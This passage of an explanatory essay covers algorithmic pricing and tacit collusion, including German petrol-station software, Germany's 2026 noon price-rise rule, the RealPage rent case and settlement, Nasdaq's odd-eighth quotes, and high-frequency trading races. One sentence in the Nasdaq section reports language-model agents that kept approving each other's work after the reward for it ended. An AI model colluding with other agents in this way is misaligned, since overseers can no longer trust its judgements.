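Faster reactions are a more serious possibility. Brown and MacKay show in a model that prices can rise without collusion when some firms reprice faster than others. Take the two sellers from earlier, whose competitive price is 3.33 and whose joint profit is highest at a price of 5. Suppose one changes its price once a week, and the other has a program that immediately chooses the best reply. The slow seller knows that its rival will partly follow any cut, so it does best to charge 3.57, and the fast one then charges 3.39. Both prices are above the competitive level, although neither seller punishes price cuts or makes a mistake. But this mechanism should raise prices even when only one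 seller is fast, and in Germany margins didn't change when only one of two stations adopted the software.

A simple matching rule could raise prices much further. If a seller knows that its rival will instantly copy any price it sets, it does best to charge 5, the cartel price. The stations' behaviour somewhat resembled this. Where both had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to respond to an increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The programs could have learned this behaviour, or a supplier could have written it into them. In theory, one matching program should be enough to raise prices, but a manager who set prices by hand might not have noticed that the rival always followed.

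The rival stations may also have had the same software supplier. Harrington (2024) reports that stations across Germany widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov point out that nobody outside the industry can observe which program a station uses, and they recommend that competition authorities carry out a census. If rivals that share a supplier account for most of the increase in margins, an authority could act against the supplier, but this would do little if margins rose just as much where rivals used unrelated programs.

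### Whether prices have come down again

The study provides little evidence about lock-in because the data in its 2021 version end in December 2018. If two stations adopted in mid-2017 and their margins began to rise a year later, the researchers could follow the higher margins for only about six months.

Markets with one adopter had the same margins as markets with none, but this does not show that one station could bring prices down by giving up the software. Most of the one-adopter markets may never have had a high-price pattern. Collina and colleagues' model gives the idea some support, because a single seller that switches to no-regret learning can undermine a cartel. To test whether a market can leave a high-price pattern, researchers would need stations that adopted the software together and later dropped it one at a time.

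No later field study has shown prices coming down again after such an episode. Reviewing the evidence from real markets, Lee cites Assad and colleagues, Brown and MacKay on unequal pricing speeds, and Musolff on Amazon sellers. All three concern how software raises prices or keeps them high.

### A new rule at the same pumps

From 1 April 2026, the German government allowed petrol stations to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, though they could still cut them at any time. It was responding to a sharp rise in fuel prices after the Iran War began on 28 February, not to pricing software. According to the government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*, the rule was meant to give drivers greater transparency and reliability, and stations that break it can be fined up to €100,000.

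The rule changed the daily price pattern at once. In *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) compared prices at nearly 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the change. Prices had been rising and falling seven or eight times a day, but after the change they peaked once, just after noon, and were lowest in the late morning.

But petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. The increase peaked at about 8 cents in the first week, then settled slightly below 6. Margins rose about 0.8 cents less at large chains than at small and independent stations. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* used a different statistical method and also found that the rule raised petrol prices, by nearly 5 cents. Neither study found a clear effect on diesel, but diesel margins were already swinging so widely that Jung and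 colleagues could easily have missed one.

These estimates come from a short and unusual period. The rule applied to every station from the same day, so there was no unaffected group in Germany to compare them with. Easter fell in the first week, and the oil market was in crisis. Petrol margins had been fairly steady before the change, and Jung and colleagues allow for holidays and wholesale prices, but they call their results preliminary.

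The rule makes it riskier to charge too little than too much. A station that sets a low price at noon can't correct it until the next day, while one that sets a high price can cut it within minutes. Every station also knows when its rivals will raise their prices, which makes it easier for them to raise prices together. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) shows that such a rule can increase average prices and leave consumers worse off.

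Many stations broke the rule, but not often enough to explain the higher margins. dpa's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) reports about 17,000 forbidden price increases by 2,995 of 15,240 stations between 1 April and 11 May. Even if no station broke the rule twice in one day, the average station broke it on less than 3 per cent of days.

Months later, the benefit for drivers had still not appeared. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reported that the government's first evaluation found steadier prices, with only six or seven changes a day, but probably not lower ones. In September, ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that the upper house of parliament was discussing whether to abolish the rule. If parliament abolished it, researchers could see whether margins returned to their earlier level or stayed higher.

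Austria has had a similar rule since 2011, but it publishes only the prices of the cheaper half of stations. A station therefore has to be cheap to be listed, much as cheaper sellers got more prominence in the simulated marketplaces. Jung and colleagues still describe the Austrian evidence as inconclusive, with no clear effect on average prices. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, found that the effects of transparency rules differed considerably between countries, with no notable change in France.

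The German reform shows that a rule can change how thousands of sellers set prices within a day without lowering what customers pay. It isn't a direct test of a remedy for algorithmic pricing, because Jung and colleagues compare brands and regions but not stations with and without pricing software. The earlier method for identifying stations that use the software would be hard to repeat, since the rule changed how often every station moved its price.

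Four weeks after the noon rule began, the government cut fuel duty by 16.7 cents a litre for two months, and stations passed most of the cut on to drivers. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* describes this as consistent with a competitive market. But stations that kept a fixed, excessive margin would also pass on a tax cut, so their passing on the cut doesn't rule out tacit collusion.

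### Rent software that pooled landlords' data

German stations can see one another's prices because the law makes them public. American landlords who used RealPage's software gave the company information that their competitors could not otherwise see. According to the government's complaint, quoted by Common Dreams, this included the rents they actually charged and other lease terms, and RealPage used it to train and run its software. The software recommended a rent for each available flat every day. Landlords didn't have to accept the recommendation, as Newsday notes, but the government alleged that RealPage discouraged them from setting rents independently.

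Pooling landlords' data could raise rents even if no program learned to punish anyone. A landlord that knows only its own vacancies has to guess whether a rival would follow a rent increase. Software with every landlord's data can estimate how high rents can go across the local market and recommend similar rents to all of them. In antitrust terms, RealPage would be the hub and the landlords the spokes.

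ProPublica published an investigation of the software in 2022. Dozens of tenants then sued. The Justice Department filed its case in 2024 and sued six of the largest landlords in January 2025. Prosecutors said one landlord had told RealPage it began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and raised them by more than 25 per cent within 11 months. The figure doesn't show how much rents rose at similar buildings nearby. RealPage's lawyer said the use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

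Estimates of the effect vary widely. Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* estimates that coordination through such software added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat. It also finds that buildings with the software cut rents more than others in weak markets and raised them more in strong ones, so part of the software's effect is a faster response to demand. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the average cost at $70 a month. Both figures come from models of what rents would have been without coordination, not from observed drops in rent after it ended.

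### What the settlement and the new laws change

On 24 November 2025, RealPage and the Justice Department agreed to a settlement, subject to a judge's approval, according to Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages. Its software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, according to Rental Housing Journal's *RealPage Agrees to Proposed Justice Department Settlement Over Rent Price-Fixing*. It may train on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and its models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.

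Under the settlement, RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned the rents of competing users, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. The Justice Department explains that RealPage can't telephone or email landlords to collect confidential data for its pricing products, or discuss pricing strategies at meetings about the software. A court-appointed monitor will check that it complies.

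Keppo and colleagues relate the RealPage case to their finding that collusion weakened when only one of two sellers could see the other's past prices. The settlement differs because it removes confidential data from the recommendations all the landlords receive but leaves advertised rents available to everyone. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing.

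A new model could also learn an old pattern from old data, as in the earlier example of two sellers whose prices had always moved together. Many of the rents that RealPage may use for training date from when competing landlords received recommendations based on one another's data. A model trained on those rents might keep recommending high rents without seeing any current confidential data. The remedy in the two-seller example was to change one seller's price alone, but the settlement doesn't require landlords to try this.

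Some new state laws go further. California's, which took effect in January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone to follow the prices such an algorithm recommends. An algorithm counts as shared if two or more parties use it and it draws on competitors' data. New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, applies only to housing. It bans landlords from setting rents with software that combines information from several owners to recommend rents or lease terms.

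No data yet show that the settlement or these laws have lowered rents. Evidence of compliance wouldn't be enough, since a landlord can stop using shared software and keep charging the same rent. Because states and cities are adopting rules at different times, researchers may eventually be able to compare buildings that used the software with similar ones that didn't, before and after each ban.

### Programs that share nothing

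Neither the settlement nor these laws would do much about programs that learn separately to keep prices high. A ban on pooling confidential data wouldn't affect two petrol stations that each run their own program and read each other's prices from a public database. The stations also wouldn't have made the agreement that antitrust law usually requires.

At a March 2026 conference reported by MLex (2026), the law professor Eric Posner said courts have been reluctant to punish firms for following each other's prices because they would have to order a firm to ignore public information when setting its price. He thought the law would have to change a great deal to address programs that independently follow each other's prices. Elizabeth Odette, an assistant attorney general in Minnesota, complained that some draft bills didn't define algorithmic pricing properly, and said states and cities would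 probably do better to focus on one industry with a known problem.

An authority could instead test how a program behaves, as Calvano and colleagues proposed. Clark and Ershov suggest running the test before firms use the program, and flagging any program that keeps prices high by responding to every price cut. The authority wouldn't need to prove an agreement or know who supplied the software. But with such a test, as with the CURB penalty, it might mistake ordinary competition for punishment of a price cut.

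### Nasdaq's missing quotes

Stock exchanges offer older and clearer cases of reform, which show how quickly publicity or a new rule can end a pattern that had survived for years among competitors. These cases don't involve learning software, so we can't tell from them how learning agents would respond. The dealers in the best-known case were people, and the fastest trading programs mostly follow rules their owners wrote.

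In the early 1990s, dealers on the American stock exchange Nasdaq quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 heavily traded stocks and found that for 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. The spread between the buying and selling prices of those stocks was therefore at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5. A customer who bought 1,000 shares paid half the spread on each share, or at least $125 in total instead of $62.50.

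Any dealer could have offered a better price by quoting an odd eighth, but had little to gain from it. Many brokers had agreed to send their orders to a particular dealer as long as that dealer matched the best quote, so a narrower quote reduced every dealer's margin without attracting much business. The threat of punishment also helped to keep spreads wide. American investigators later found that dealers had harassed colleagues who narrowed theirs.

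Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) describes what followed. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened in Apple and Intel on the next trading day. In the four stocks for which the researchers had each dealer's quotes, virtually all the dealers made the change together.

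The dealers' costs can't have halved overnight, so the old spreads reflected more than the cost of trading these stocks. Why publicity worked is less clear. It made lawsuits and an investigation much more likely, which changed the payoffs. It also gave every dealer the same reason to expect the others to change on the same day. The dealers had been profiting from wide spreads, so that expectation alone probably wouldn't have been enough to make them change.

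Twenty-four dealers settled with the Justice Department in 1996 and agreed to record and check a sample of their traders' telephone calls. From January 1997, dealers had to display customers' orders that offered a better price than their own quotes, so customers could compete with them directly. *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks* (Barclay, Christie and colleagues, 1999) found that spreads fell by about another 30 per cent, so publicity had not removed all of the excess. The 1997 rule made narrower spreads appear whether or not dealers wanted them, so it didn't depend on their fear of being caught.

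Publicity would have to change pricing software by influencing the firms that run it. A program with a fixed set of inputs can't respond to a newspaper's criticism of its prices, and Cahyono's language-model agents mostly kept approving each other's work even after they were notified that the reward for it had ended. These firms can read the news and change or replace their software, but they are less likely to do so if they can say that nobody agreed to anything and that the software chose the price.

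### The race for speed

Trading firms spend large sums to be slightly faster than one another. Suppose two firms compete for trades worth 100, and each can buy faster equipment for 20. If neither buys it, each wins half the trades and earns 50. If only one buys it, that firm wins every trade and earns 80, while the other earns nothing. If both buy it, they again split the trades but earn only 30 each. Each firm is better off buying whatever the other does, so both buy and earn less than if neither had.

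Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the rules of modern exchanges cause a race for speed. Exchanges process orders one at a time in order of arrival. When public news changes what a share is worth, a dealer rushes to cancel its outdated quote while other firms rush to trade against it. If ten firms are equally fast and one of them has posted the quote, one of the other nine will trade against it before the dealer can cancel nine times out of ten. These odds stay the same if all ten become faster. Dealers cover the expected loss by charging wider spreads, so ordinary investors pay for the race.

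The researchers measured one such opportunity, between a fund traded in New York and a futures contract traded in Chicago that both follow the same 500 shares. As competition made firms faster between 2005 and 2011, the typical price gap's duration fell from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

Their proposed remedy is a mechanism redesign called the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at one price. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval, which happens one time in 10,000. If several firms want to trade against an old quote, they must compete by offering a better price, so the dealer who posted it no longer loses the full difference between the old price and the new one.

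Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, estimated what such a change might be worth. They used London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they could see who lost each race as well as who won. A typical large British share had about one race a minute, most often lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20 per cent of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half a tick, but they estimated that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 per cent, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets.

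The 17 per cent is a calculation from a market that still had the race, not a measured result of reform. Traders would adapt to batch auctions, and some might move to exchanges that kept the old rules. Taiwan's stock exchange made the opposite change on 23 March 2020, when it switched from matching orders in batches every five seconds to continuous trading. But the switch came during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, so a simple comparison of trading costs before and after would mix the effects of the two. Investors who dislike waiting five seconds also might not notice a delay of a tenth of a second. Taiwan's experience therefore shows that a large stock market can operate with batches, but not whether very short batches would work elsewhere.

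Budish, Lee and Shim point out in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges earn much of their profit by selling fast connections and data to the trading firms that race. Exchanges could end the race by switching to batch auctions, but they would lose income because those products would become less valuable. No trading firm can end the race alone, so the change may have to come from a regulator.
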